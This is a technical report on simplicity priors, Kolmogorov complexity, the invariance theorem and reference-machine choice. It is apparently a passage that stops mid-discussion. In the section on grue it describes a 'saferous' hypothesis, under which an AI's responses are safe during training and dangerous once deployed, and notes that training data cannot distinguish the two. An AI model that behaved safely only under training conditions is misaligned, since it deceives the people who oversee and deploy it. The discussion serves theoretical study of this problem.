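# Simplicity Priors and Shared Inductive Biases as Tie-Breakers Between Equally Predictive Hypotheses

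## Why equally good predictions leave a choice open

The same observations usually fit more than one explanation, and studying them more closely does not settle which to choose. Choosing one therefore requires something besides the evidence. The best-known candidate is Occam's razor, the advice to take the simplest explanation that fits. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed addressing this old problem with a simplicity prior, a way of setting starting beliefs that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. This raises the further question of whether a preference for simplicity leads separate learners, meaning any people or computer programs that form expectations from data, to the same explanation without communicating.

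### Bayes' rule when the evidence is neutral

Probability theory makes the problem exact. A *hypothesis*, for this purpose, is a claim about how the data come about, definite enough to give each possible observation a probability. The *prior* P(h) is a learner's confidence in hypothesis h before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* P(e | h) is the probability that h gives to the evidence e, and the *posterior* P(h | e) is the learner's confidence in h afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

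P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The term P(e), the overall probability of the evidence, is usually hard to work out. A comparison of two hypotheses gets rid of it. Write the rule once for h₁ and once for h₂, divide the first line by the second, and P(e) cancels:

P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = [P(e | h₁) / P(e | h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The evidence affects the posterior odds only through the likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses. So if both hypotheses give the evidence the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

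Suppose a doctor is weighing two disorders, one ten times as common as the other among patients of this sort, and orders a blood test that comes back positive in 90% of cases of either. A positive result leaves the odds at 10 to 1. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the likelihood ratios of independent results multiply, and each of these ratios is 1.

A second doctor, from a region where the second disorder is the more common one, starts at odds of 1 to 10. Even if the two doctors share every test result, they will stay exactly as far apart as they began, because both disorders make those results equally likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) makes the general point that once people agree on the likelihoods, any dispute about what a result means comes from their priors.

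Doctors can base their priors on case counts, but there are no similar data on how often theories of gravity turn out true. For hypotheses like that, *Inductive Logic* lists other grounds for a prior, including whether the hypothesis is simple, whether it looks ad hoc, and whether it has a reasonable causal mechanism.

### One example, many rules

*What They Do When in Doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020), a study of how neural networks generalise from very few examples, includes a puzzle that shows how easily hypotheses can fit the same data equally well. If a function f maps 3 to 6, what is f(4)?

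Given only that f(3) = 6, f(4) is 8 if the rule is "double the input", 7 if the rule is "add three", and 6 if the function always returns 6. All three rules are reasonable and give the single example probability 1. f(4) could also be any other number z, because the rule f(x) = 6 + (z − 6)(x − 3) returns 6 at 3 and z at 4.

A second example would still leave more than one possible rule. If f(4) turns out to be 8, "add three" and "always 6" are ruled out, but x² − 5x + 12 also passes through both points, and it gives 12 at x = 5 where doubling gives 10. In general, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them, but infinitely many remain.

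Most people answer 8 or 7 without hesitation, so something in them must lead them to those answers. This is called *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when the data do not favour either. "Bias" is not a criticism here. In a learner that follows Bayes' rule, the inductive bias is the prior, which can be written down. A neural network's inductive bias comes from its design and training, and researchers have to infer it from what the network does. Kharitonov and Chaabouni rely on a principle from Noam Chomsky's work on language, which says that if a learner makes a generalisation that nothing in the training data points to, the cause lies in the learner.

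The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning show that a learner cannot do without any such bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a learner who guesses each morning for three days whether breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged evenly over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the time, including one that expects tasty oatmeal because yesterday's was bad.

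The conclusion some computer scientists have drawn, that all learning algorithms are equally good, depends on averaging evenly over every possible continuation of the data. This is a strange assumption. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that under it, even after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky would be as likely to be green as blue. A learner that tries to be impartial by weighting every continuation equally therefore still has an inductive bias, and one that prevents it from learning anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the "equally good" reading and keep a weaker statement, which is enough here: for any rule that goes from data alone to conclusions, there are situations where it does badly and some other rule does well.

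Lattimore and Hutter think a single bias, towards problems with some structure, could work everywhere that matters. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states that a preference for low complexity is sufficient for learning on low-complexity data. This claim is about whether learning succeeds, so two learners could both do well by preferring simplicity and still choose different hypotheses in a particular tie.

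### A tie on the data and a complete tie

"Equally predictive" can mean two things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Two hypotheses *tie on the data* when they fit everything observed so far but differ on some observation not yet made. Doubling and adding three tie after the single example f(3) = 6. Observing f(4) would rule out at least one of them, since doubling predicts 8 and adding three predicts 7. Kharitonov and Chaabouni describe the general case, in which two rules give the same, correct output for every training input but different outputs for at least one held-out input.

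Two hypotheses are in a *complete tie* when they give the same probability to every possible observation and differ only in their claims about what can't be observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's laws yield exactly the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. The likelihood ratio between these two hypotheses is 1 for any possible evidence, so no evidence can change the prior odds.

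Complete ties also arise between learners that build statistical models. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probability of every outcome x of the observable quantities X:

P(X = x | Alice's model) = P(X = x | Bob's model), for all x

Learners that predict equally well may still have models with quite different *latent variables*, which are quantities a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

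Suppose two lamps on a panel are both lit half the time and both dark the other half. In Alice's model, a hidden switch flips at random and controls both lamps. In Bob's model, there is no switch; the left lamp lights at random and the right lamp copies it. Both models give probability one half to both lamps being lit, one half to both being dark, and zero to anything else. But Alice believes in an object that Bob does not, so they have different *ontologies*. An ontology is the set of entities and latent variables a learner uses to model the world.

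Alice and Bob's complete tie becomes only a tie on the data if someone can cut the wire to the left lamp. Alice would then expect the right lamp to go on lighting half the time, while Bob would expect it to stay dark. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin raised this objection to claims of empirical equivalence in 1991. They argued that new instruments and methods keep changing what counts as observable, so two theories can be judged equivalent only relative to the science of the day. The definition of a complete tie therefore needs a fixed set of possible observations.

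When learners resolve a tie on the data differently, they make different predictions. An experimenter can therefore see which hypothesis each one chose, and a later observation can prove one of them wrong. Over many such cases, the results can show whether preferring simpler hypotheses leads to better predictions. In a complete tie, the simpler and more elaborate hypotheses always make the same predictions, so no observation can favor the learner who prefers simplicity. To find out whether two learners chose the same hypothesis, an experimenter would have to look inside their models.

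### The argument from simplicity to a shared ontology

Some evidence suggests that learners end up with similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell observe that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be infeasible unless they had already divided the world into roughly the things adults have words for. They add that today's neural networks appear to contain representations of concepts that humans recognise, and that engineers have had success grafting and merging separately trained networks. They conclude that convergence is largely the default. This evidence doesn't establish the cause, because human babies share a basic brain structure as well as a world, and many networks share a design and much of their training data.

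A common preference for simplicity would be an attractive explanation because it would apply to any learner. But it would conflict with what *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes as the establishment view among Bayesians, that a prior expresses assumptions suited to only some circumstances and no prior is universal. The paper contrasts this view with the approach Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, whose advocates claim that there is a universal prior. If they are right, learners might have a common standard to converge on.

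Spelled out, the argument has four numbered premises, the last of which is also its conclusion:

1. Rival hypotheses tie: they predict the evidence equally well.
2. Learners prefer the simpler hypothesis.
3. What counts as simpler is the same for all learners.
4. So learners choose the same hypothesis and share an ontology.

Premise 1 is safe for ties on the data, since the curve-fitting result guarantees infinitely many rivals. It is less safe for complete ties. Laudan and Leplin deny that every theory has an equivalent rival and want each case shown separately. Their objection limits how often the argument applies, but we still need a way to choose when two hypotheses do tie completely, as Newton's resting and drifting universes do.

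The argument depends mostly on premise 3. One learner might have doubling built in and have to compose "add three" from three steps of adding one, while another has "add three" built in and has to compose doubling from smaller parts. Both prefer the rule that is simpler for them, as premise 2 requires, but the first answers 8 and the second answers 7.

The conclusion also requires a single simplest hypothesis, and it is not obvious that the lamp example has one. A third learner, Carol, might hold that the *right* lamp lights at random and the left one copies it. Her hypothesis is the mirror image of Bob's, and it is hard to see how any measure of simplicity could separate the two unless it already treats left and right differently. Alice and Bob also show that learners can make all the same predictions without sharing an ontology.

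Testing premises 2 and 3 requires an exact definition of simplicity. The next section defines it as the length of the shortest computer program that does the job, known as Kolmogorov complexity. The following two sections examine premise 3 in theory. One covers whether there is good reason to treat any particular programming language as the right one for measuring length. The other covers whether learners that measure simplicity differently still come to agree as data accumulate. If they do, part of the conclusion would hold even if premise 3 were false. The report then turns to actual neural networks, covering first whether they prefer simple functions at all (premise 2) and then whether networks of different designs resolve the same ambiguous data in the same way (premise 3). The remaining tests concern premise 4. They include theorems about when learners that predict alike must share a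 concept, experiments with networks trained on the same physics, and comparisons of the internal representations of large models.

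## Program length as a measure of simplicity

One rough measure of a hypothesis's simplicity is the number of words it takes to state, but English is too imprecise for this. *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004) describes Berry's paradox: the phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" defines that integer in ten. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently avoided the problem by allowing only descriptions that a computer can execute.

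### Programs as descriptions

A *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936 as a model of a person calculating by fixed rules, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. Most Turing machines do one job, but a *universal* machine U can do the job of any other. When U is given a code number i for the machine Tᵢ, followed by an input q, it does what Tᵢ would do with q.

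U(i, q) = Tᵢ(q)

Infinitely many machines have this property, and so do ordinary programming languages such as Python and LISP. The one a theorist picks for measuring lengths is the *reference machine*. Its input is a string of bits p, the program, and its output is U(p). The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

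Here |p| is the number of bits in p. If we can state a hypothesis exactly, we can write it as a string, so it has a complexity too. This complexity, K_U(h), is the length of the shortest program that outputs the hypothesis h.

The Python program `print("0"*10**6)` prints a million zeros. It is 16 characters long, or 128 bits at 8 bits a character, so the complexity of a million zeros is at most about 128 bits with Python as the reference machine.

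The coin flips have no pattern to exploit, so the program has to contain them. Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* works out the overhead on a reference machine based on LISP, where every string x satisfies

K(x) ≤ |x| + K(|x|) + 441

The 441 bits hold the copying instructions, K(|x|) is the number of bits needed to specify the string's length, and |x| is the number of bits in the string itself. A looser bound from the same work, K(x) ≤ 2|x| + 140, limits the middle term. Since 1,000,000 has 20 binary digits, specifying it takes at most 180 bits. Any record of a million flips can therefore be produced by a program of at most 1,000,621 bits.

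Hardly any record of n coin flips has a program much shorter than n bits. There are 2ⁿ possible records but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs shorter than n − c bits, and each program produces at most one record. So fewer than one record in 2ᶜ has a program that short. With c = 10, fewer than one record in 1,024 can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

### From program lengths to a prior

A fair coin is exactly as likely to produce a million zeros as any other record of a million flips. Both have probability 2^(−1,000,000). Solomonoff's idea was to put the randomness one step earlier, in the program. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, pictures a monkey at a computer in place of the traditional monkey at a typewriter. If every bit typed is 0 or 1 with equal chance, a particular program p comes up with probability 2^(−|p|). Adding up the programs that lead to the same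 data gives the *Solomonoff prior*:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x

"Minimal" means that the machine's output begins with x once it has read all of p, but not before. Some such rule is necessary because the sum would otherwise be infinite. If every longer string that starts with p also counted as a program for x, the one-bit extensions would together contribute as much as p, the two-bit extensions would contribute the same amount again, and so on. Bédard explains that Solomonoff's first version had this flaw. Leonid Levin and Chaitin fixed it in the 1970s by requiring programs to mark their own end. From here on, K is the complexity for such programs.

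Short programs dominate the sum. The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K_U(x)), and Bédard proves that, for the version of the prior that covers complete outputs, all the other programs together raise the total by at most a constant factor. With the Python figures, a million zeros have a prior probability of at least about 2^(−128), while a typical record of a million coin flips has one near 2^(−1,000,000).

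The Solomonoff prior is a distribution over data, but it contains a prior over hypotheses. Sterkenburg shows that the same distribution can take the form of a weighted average of the predictions of all the hypotheses in a very broad class, roughly those that some program can generate from random bits. According to *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, weights of 2^(−K_U(h)) give this average up to a constant factor. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, write the resulting simplicity prior as

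P(h) = 2^(−K_U(h)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the weights add up to 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, see in this a compromise between Occam's razor and the advice of Epicurus to keep every theory that agrees with the observations. A learner with this prior keeps all of them, at unequal weights.

For two hypotheses that tie, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, and Z cancels:

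P(h₁ | e) / P(h₂ | e) = 2^(K_U(h₂) − K_U(h₁))

Each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's odds.

### Bits for the hypothesis and bits for the data

Most hypotheses do not fix the data completely. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads 90% of the time is compatible with every possible sequence of flips, so a full description must include both the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help. In coding theory, an efficient code gives an outcome of probability P a codeword of about −log₂ P bits, so likely outcomes get shorter codewords. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and four times 1/64. With codewords of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6 bits, reporting the winner takes 2 bits on average, compared with 3 bits for a code that ignores the odds.

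The *two-part description length* of data D under hypothesis h adds the two costs:

L(h, D) = K_U(h) − log₂ P(D | h)

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, gives the matching inequality, which is that K(D) is at most this sum, up to a constant, for any computable hypothesis h. The sum is also the basis of the *minimum description length* principle in statistics, which is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest total.

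A record of a million coin flips with 900,000 heads takes 1,000,000 bits to encode under the hypothesis that the coin is fair, and 468,996 bits under the hypothesis that it lands heads 90% of the time. Stating the bias adds perhaps a few dozen bits to the hypothesis but shortens the encoded data by more than half a million. A third hypothesis could specify the exact record, leaving no data to encode, but for almost every such record the hypothesis itself would take about 469,000 bits, so the total length would be about the same as with the 90% hypothesis.

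The hypothesis with the shortest two-part length L(h, D) also has the highest posterior, because 2^(−L(h, D)) equals 2^(−K_U(h)) × P(D | h), which is the prior times the likelihood apart from the constant Z. In a tie, the second part of the length is the same for both hypotheses, so only the first part, K_U(h), separates them. For example, the data takes 468,996 bits under both "90% heads forever" and "90% heads for the first million flips, then 50%".

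Solomonoff's average cannot break a complete tie, because its hypotheses are probability distributions over data. Alice's hidden-switch model of the two lamps and Bob's copying model are the same distribution, so they are a single entry in the average. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* suggests that the choice of a coordinate system for the universe may be a similar case, in which a great many descriptions lead to one distribution. To decide between Alice and Bob by program length, a learner must measure the models written out in full, including their hidden parts. Alice's model has one more part to specify, which might take a few bits. Whether a few bits are enough to decide between the models depends on how firmly the theory fixes K.

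### The invariance theorem

K_U(x) depends on U. The *invariance theorem*, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found, limits how much. For any two reference machines U and V there are constants a and b such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + a  and  K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + b

The proof uses an interpreter. Since U is universal, there is a program s for U, of length a bits, that reads any program for V and does what V would do with it. For any string x, let q be the shortest program that produces x on V, so that |q| = K_V(x). Given s followed by q, U uses the interpreter to run q and produces x. This combined program is a + K_V(x) bits long, and the shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than that, which proves the first inequality. The second follows in the same way from an interpreter of length b that runs U's programs on V.

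The interpreter does not depend on x, so a and b are the same whether x is two digits or an encyclopedia. Together the inequalities imply that the two complexities never differ by more than the larger of a and b. This bound is the *invariance constant* of the pair.

The proof requires that U can run another machine's program unchanged, with only a fixed string added in front. Bédard points out that some universal machines cannot. For example, a machine could accept programs only in unary notation, as rows of ones. It would still be universal, but a 20-bit program would become a row of more than a million ones, and no constant would bound the difference in length. Theorists exclude such machines and call the rest *additively optimal*.

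Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that the constant for reasonable machines would be hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Kolmogorov concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically unique, which is fair for a novel whose text runs to millions of bits.

Still, small differences between languages add up to tens or hundreds of bits. An alternative version of *The Limits of Mathematics* uses a dialect of the same LISP that writes out brackets the other dialect leaves implicit. The extra brackets lengthen the copying instructions from 441 bits to 525 and raise the guaranteed bound for a million coin flips by 112 bits, from 1,000,621 to 1,000,733.

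### What a change of machine can do to a tie

Suppose h₁ and h₂ tie, and h₁ is simpler on U by a gap of g bits:

g = K_U(h₂) − K_U(h₁) > 0

A second learner measures the same hypotheses on V. By the theorem, h₂ can be shorter on V than on U by at most a bits, and h₁ can be longer by at most b bits. In the worst case both happen at once:

K_V(h₂) − K_V(h₁) ≥ (K_U(h₂) − a) − (K_U(h₁) + b) = g − (a + b)

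So h₁ is certain to remain the simpler hypothesis on V only if g exceeds a + b. By the same reasoning in the other direction, the gap on V is at most g + a + b. Since the prior odds are 2 to the power of the gap, moving from U to V can multiply or divide them by as much as 2^(a+b).

With a gap of 10 bits, a learner on U favours h₁ by 1,024 to 1. The table gives the odds in favour of h₁ that the theorem still allows on V.

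| Gap on U | a + b | Odds for h₁ on U | Odds for h₁ on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 4 bits | 1,024 to 1 | from 64 to 1, up to 16,384 to 1 |
| 10 bits | 20 bits | 1,024 to 1 | from 1 to 1,024, up to about a billion to 1 |
| 10 bits | 200 bits | 1,024 to 1 | from 1 to 2^190, up to 2^210 to 1 |
| 1,000 bits | 200 bits | 2^1,000 to 1 | from 2^800 to 1, up to 2^1,200 to 1 |

In the second row, V may favor the other hypothesis by the same margin. Two learners could then both follow Occam's razor, see the same evidence, and favor opposite hypotheses at odds of 1,024 to 1. Even that row is optimistic, because it assumes two interpreters that average only 10 bits each. In Chaitin's LISP, a program that just reads a string of marked bits and copies it out takes 140 bits, and an interpreter for an unrelated language would presumably be longer. The third row is closer to what Kolmogorov's guess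 implies.

A short law and a hypothesis that lists a thousand arbitrary exceptions differ in program length by more than a few hundred bits. The law has the shorter program on any two machines with interpreters of moderate length, so the theorem supports Occam's razor in such cases. But the ties people argue about tend to be between hypotheses that are both short. "Double the input" and "add three" each take a handful of symbols in most languages, and a gap of a few bits between them on one machine does not establish which would be shorter on another.

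The guarantee does not cover even some cases that look obvious. After a million zeros, "zeros forever" and "zeros up to this point, then ones" fit the data equally well. The second hypothesis has to specify where the change occurs, which takes 20 bits or somewhat more for a typical position around the millionth, well short of the 200 bits the guarantee requires. Most machines anyone would think of using do prefer "zeros forever", but the invariance theorem does not explain why.

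The bound is a worst case. The odds reverse only if V is awkward for h₁ and convenient for h₂. If a change of language lengthens both programs by the same amount, as extra punctuation might, the gap doesn't change. So two learners with similar languages may well agree on which hypothesis is simpler in many cases where the gap is small. The theorem cannot identify those cases, because the bound depends only on the length of the interpreters.

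For mirror-image hypotheses such as Bob's and Carol's, the gap in complexity is almost certainly too small to guarantee that the same one is simpler on both U and V. Adding an instruction to swap left and right turns a program that writes out Bob's model into one that writes out Carol's. On every machine, their complexities therefore differ by at most the length of that instruction.

All of this applies to weights of the form 2^(−K). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* also examines a prior that weights each hypothesis by the total probability that random code on a universal machine produces it. This prior has a more direct justification because it doesn't separately invoke the shortest program, but it is less stable, since changing the machine can shift its weights by more than any constant factor.

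### Choosing the machines first or the sequence first

Textbooks often play down the constant. Bédard calls the choice of machine irrelevant for sufficiently long strings. Sterkenburg objects that this depends on the order in which one makes the choices.

Suppose two people fix their machines U and V before any data come in. The invariance constant c is then fixed too, and as the sequence grows to n symbols, the difference in complexity per symbol is at most c/n. With c = 1,000 bits, that is 0.1 bits per symbol after 10,000 symbols and 0.001 after a million. In the limit it vanishes. In logical notation the theorem has the form

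for all U and V, there is a c such that, for all x: |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

Now start from the other end, with one given sequence x, and choose the machines afterwards. The constant no longer limits anything, because each new pair of machines brings its own:

for all x and all c, there are U and V such that: |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| > c

Both statements are true. Suppose a particular record of a million coin flips has a complexity of about a million bits on U. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a machine that is just like U except that one very short program produces a chosen string. For instance, V could print the record when its program is the single bit 0, and run whatever follows the first bit as a program for U when that bit is 1. V is still universal, since it can run any program for U with one extra bit, but the complexity of the record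 on V is 1 bit. The invariance theorem still holds because an interpreter for V on U must contain the record, which makes *a* about a million bits long.

The choice of machine can also make a seemingly simple string complex. The same paper describes a universal machine that hardly ever produces strings of zeros, so these strings count as more complex than any others of the same length. The next section discusses whether there is a principled reason to exclude such machines.

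Sterkenburg adds that the Solomonoff priors have the same problem. Two of these priors can assign a given sequence probabilities that differ by any ratio, depending on the machines that define them.

When two existing learners face a tie, the first statement applies, because their machines are already chosen and c is fixed. That statement is reassuring because it divides c by n, the length of the data. But the two tied hypotheses are short, fixed strings that do not grow as observations accumulate, so the constant does not shrink relative to the gap between them. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) makes the general point that the constant can be arbitrarily large and has a very large effect on short strings. The learners' disagreement therefore does not shrink unless new data rule out one of the hypotheses.

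### What it costs that K is uncomputable

Giving every learner the same reference machine would remove the disagreement only in theory, because no program can compute K_U(x) for every x.

Bédard uses Berry's paradox to prove that no program can compute K. Suppose such a program existed. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above B bits. This second program consists of some fixed instructions plus the number B, which takes about 2 log₂ B + 1 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. If the fixed instructions take 10,000 bits and B is 20,000, the whole program takes about 10,030 bits. But by the definition of K, no program of 20,000 bits or fewer can print that string, which is a contradiction.

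A learner can still approximate K_U(x) from above. It runs all possible programs, alternating between them a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches K_U(x). But the learner can't tell when the estimate is exact, because a shorter program that is still running may later print x. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) shows that, at every stage of such a procedure, the estimates for many strings are still too high.

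*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that anyone can establish an upper bound on complexity by exhibiting a program, but there is no general way to prove that the program is the shortest. Chaitin proved the stronger result that every consistent system of axioms has a complexity threshold that it cannot prove any particular string exceeds. Bédard illustrates this with the standard axioms of set theory. If the axioms' own complexity is 5,000 bits, they do not prove that any particular 6,000-bit string has a complexity greater than 5,000 bits, even though the overwhelming majority of such strings do.

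Nobody can in general confirm which of two tied hypotheses is simpler. Suppose the shortest known program for h₁ has 120 bits and the shortest known program for h₂ has 130. Both figures are upper bounds, so someone may later find a 90-bit program for h₂. Two learners with the same reference machine, prior and evidence can therefore prefer different hypotheses because one has searched longer for short programs.

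Estimating a sequence's complexity from the frequencies of its digits can give a figure that is far too high. By this measure, the digits of π look like random noise, and Bédard calculates that a simple frequency-based code needs 40 billion bits for the first ten billion of them. A learner that knows a formula for π can generate the same digits with a program a few lines long.

Researchers who need actual numbers use computable substitutes. One is the output length of an ordinary compression program such as zip. Hutter warns that with such substitutes it is hard to assess how close the approximation is, and that most of the theory's theorems no longer hold. Another is Levin's time-bounded complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

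Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ time(p) : U(p) = x }

A measure that counts running time as well as length can be computed, because a program that runs for too long can be ruled out. However, it differs from length alone as a measure of simplicity, and can favour a long, fast program over a short, slow one.

Approximating the Solomonoff predictor also worsens its predictions. Sterkenburg notes that the exact predictor's distinctive merit is that it eventually succeeds on every computable pattern, and that no version a computer can run has this merit. Li and Teng bound the error of predictors that are nearly exact. Let η be the average number of bits by which an approximate predictor falls short of the exact one on data drawn from the Solomonoff average itself. If the data instead come from a process of complexity K, the exact predictor's total squared error is at most of order K, however long the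 sequence. For the approximate predictor, the bound rises to order K + η × 2^K, and Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many processes some approximation has an error that large.

Their proof relies on opening stretches of data that are rare. Suppose the Solomonoff average gives one such opening a probability of 2^(−30), and a predictor guesses blindly for N steps whenever it appears. This adds at most N × 2^(−30) bits to the predictor's average error. An allowance of η = 0.01 therefore permits more than ten million blind guesses in a row, and the predictor makes all of them in a world that begins that way. Averaged over worlds drawn from the prior, the extra error is only of order η. So two learners that approximate the same simplicity prior equally well could agree in nearly every world they are likely to meet, and still make different predictions for millions of steps in an unusual one.

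## Whether any reference machine is the right one

If one reference machine were the right one, premise 3 would be safe. Learners who measured simplicity on any other machine would be mistaken, and those who used the right one would agree. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word to give a reason to doubt that such a standard exists.

An object is *grue* if it has been observed and is green, or if it has not been observed and is blue. Every emerald observed so far is green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the data equally well, but they predict different colors for the next emerald.

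Goodman argued that whether green or grue is simpler depends on which words one starts with. In English, the definition of grue is longer and mentions observation, which seems to break the tie in favour of green. But let *bleen* cover objects that are observed and blue, or unobserved and green. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen", so green would seem contrived to that speaker.

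### A gruesome machine

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) applies the same argument to universal machines. Suppose a sequence begins with ten zeros. In Python, the two-line program `while True: print(0)` prints zeros forever. A program for ten zeros followed by ones needs a counter and a second loop, and Neth's version is about three times as long. A learner that measures length in Python therefore expects another zero. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter, so a learner that measures length on that machine expects a one.

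A machine that favors grue-like hypotheses can be easy to describe. Let G be a machine that runs Python programs but flips every output bit after the tenth. The two-line program that prints zeros forever in ordinary Python prints ten zeros and then ones on G, and the longer program that prints ten zeros and then ones in ordinary Python prints zeros forever on G. If "zeros forever" is simpler by 20 bits in ordinary Python, "ten zeros, then ones" is simpler by exactly 20 bits on G.

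G looks more complicated than Python if you start from Python, because G is then Python with an extra step. If you start from G, Python is the machine with the extra step, since flipping the same bits again restores them. The same interpreter, which runs Python code and flips the bits after the tenth, emulates G when it runs on Python and emulates Python when it runs on G.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version of grue from AI safety. A response is "saferous" if it is safe while a certain condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The condition can be any that holds throughout a system's training and fails once people start using the system. Every safe response in training is therefore also saferous, so the training data can't distinguish between the two.

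Some argue that any prior can be described as a preference for simplicity, because one can always design a code that gives short codewords to whatever the prior favours. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) states that, for any finite set of hypotheses, every prior that rules none of them out matches some code's simplicity prior to within a factor of two. Suppose a learner gives grue a probability of 90% and green 10%. A code with a 1-bit word for grue and a 4-bit word for green produces weights of 1/2 and 1/16, each within a factor of two of the learner's probability, so by that code's standard the learner is following Occam's razor.

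Premise 2 is then true of every learner, so it explains nothing about any of them. To be informative, it needs a restriction on which reference machines are allowed. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2022) reaches the related conclusion that what the theory calls simplicity is a specific inductive assumption and cannot justify the razor.

### Bad priors for a learner that acts

A learner that only predicts has some protection against a bad reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, note that when a Solomonoff predictor faces a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the bound on how many wrong predictions it makes by only a constant. They prove that a learner that also chooses actions has no such protection.

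Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI weights every computable environment by its simplicity and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter scale the rewards so that the best possible future has a value of 1 and the worst has a value of 0.

They start with any rule of conduct π that a computer can follow. They then define an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual weighted average of environments as long as the agent obeys π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent disobeys. A suitable universal prior assigns this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the ordinary weights by ε/2, where ε is a small number. The punishing environment's share of the total weight is then 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% if ε is 0.01.

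While the agent obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary average give the same probability to everything it sees, so its odds stay at about 99 to 1 in favor of the punishing environment. Disobeying is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), about 0.0099, because the agent expects a reward only in the 1% of cases where the threat is empty. Obeying is worth more than 0.01 unless the agent already expects very little reward under π. So it obeys, and never makes the one observation that would show the threat to be empty.

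Leike and Hutter call this the *dogmatic prior*. They show that for any behaviour of an agent with a finite lifetime, some universal prior makes that behaviour the only optimal one. The result also undermines Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments. On a suitably chosen machine, any computable policy can score close to the maximum, and an AIXI built on a different machine can score close to the minimum. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to converge to optimal action.

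The problem is less severe if the agent also has a drive to explore, because it will then sometimes test the threat. But this doesn't settle which hypothesis the agent should favour before the test.

Another of Leike and Hutter's constructions makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares only about the next m steps. Each program on this machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all possible scramblings, the agent's actions have no effect on what it expects to see, so it has no reason to prefer one action over another. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

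### Small machines and natural ones

Rejecting such machines as contrived and having learners use a natural one, as many people would suggest, requires a definition of "natural" that does not already assume a particular machine, and this is hard to give. A rule to pick the machine with the shortest description requires a choice of language for the descriptions, and G and Python each have a short description in terms of the other. Counting parts is not much better. A designer can often give a Turing machine fewer internal states by giving it more symbols, so the smallest machine by one count need not be the smallest by another.

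The physicist Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define naturalness without favouring any machine, on the idea that unnatural machines should be hard for others to emulate. In his scheme, a universal machine reads random bits until it happens to start emulating a second machine, which then emulates a third, and so on. If this process settled into spending a fixed share of its time on each machine, the shares would measure naturalness. Müller proved that it never settles this way over the set of all machines. Leike and Hutter mention the attempt and do not foresee an answer.

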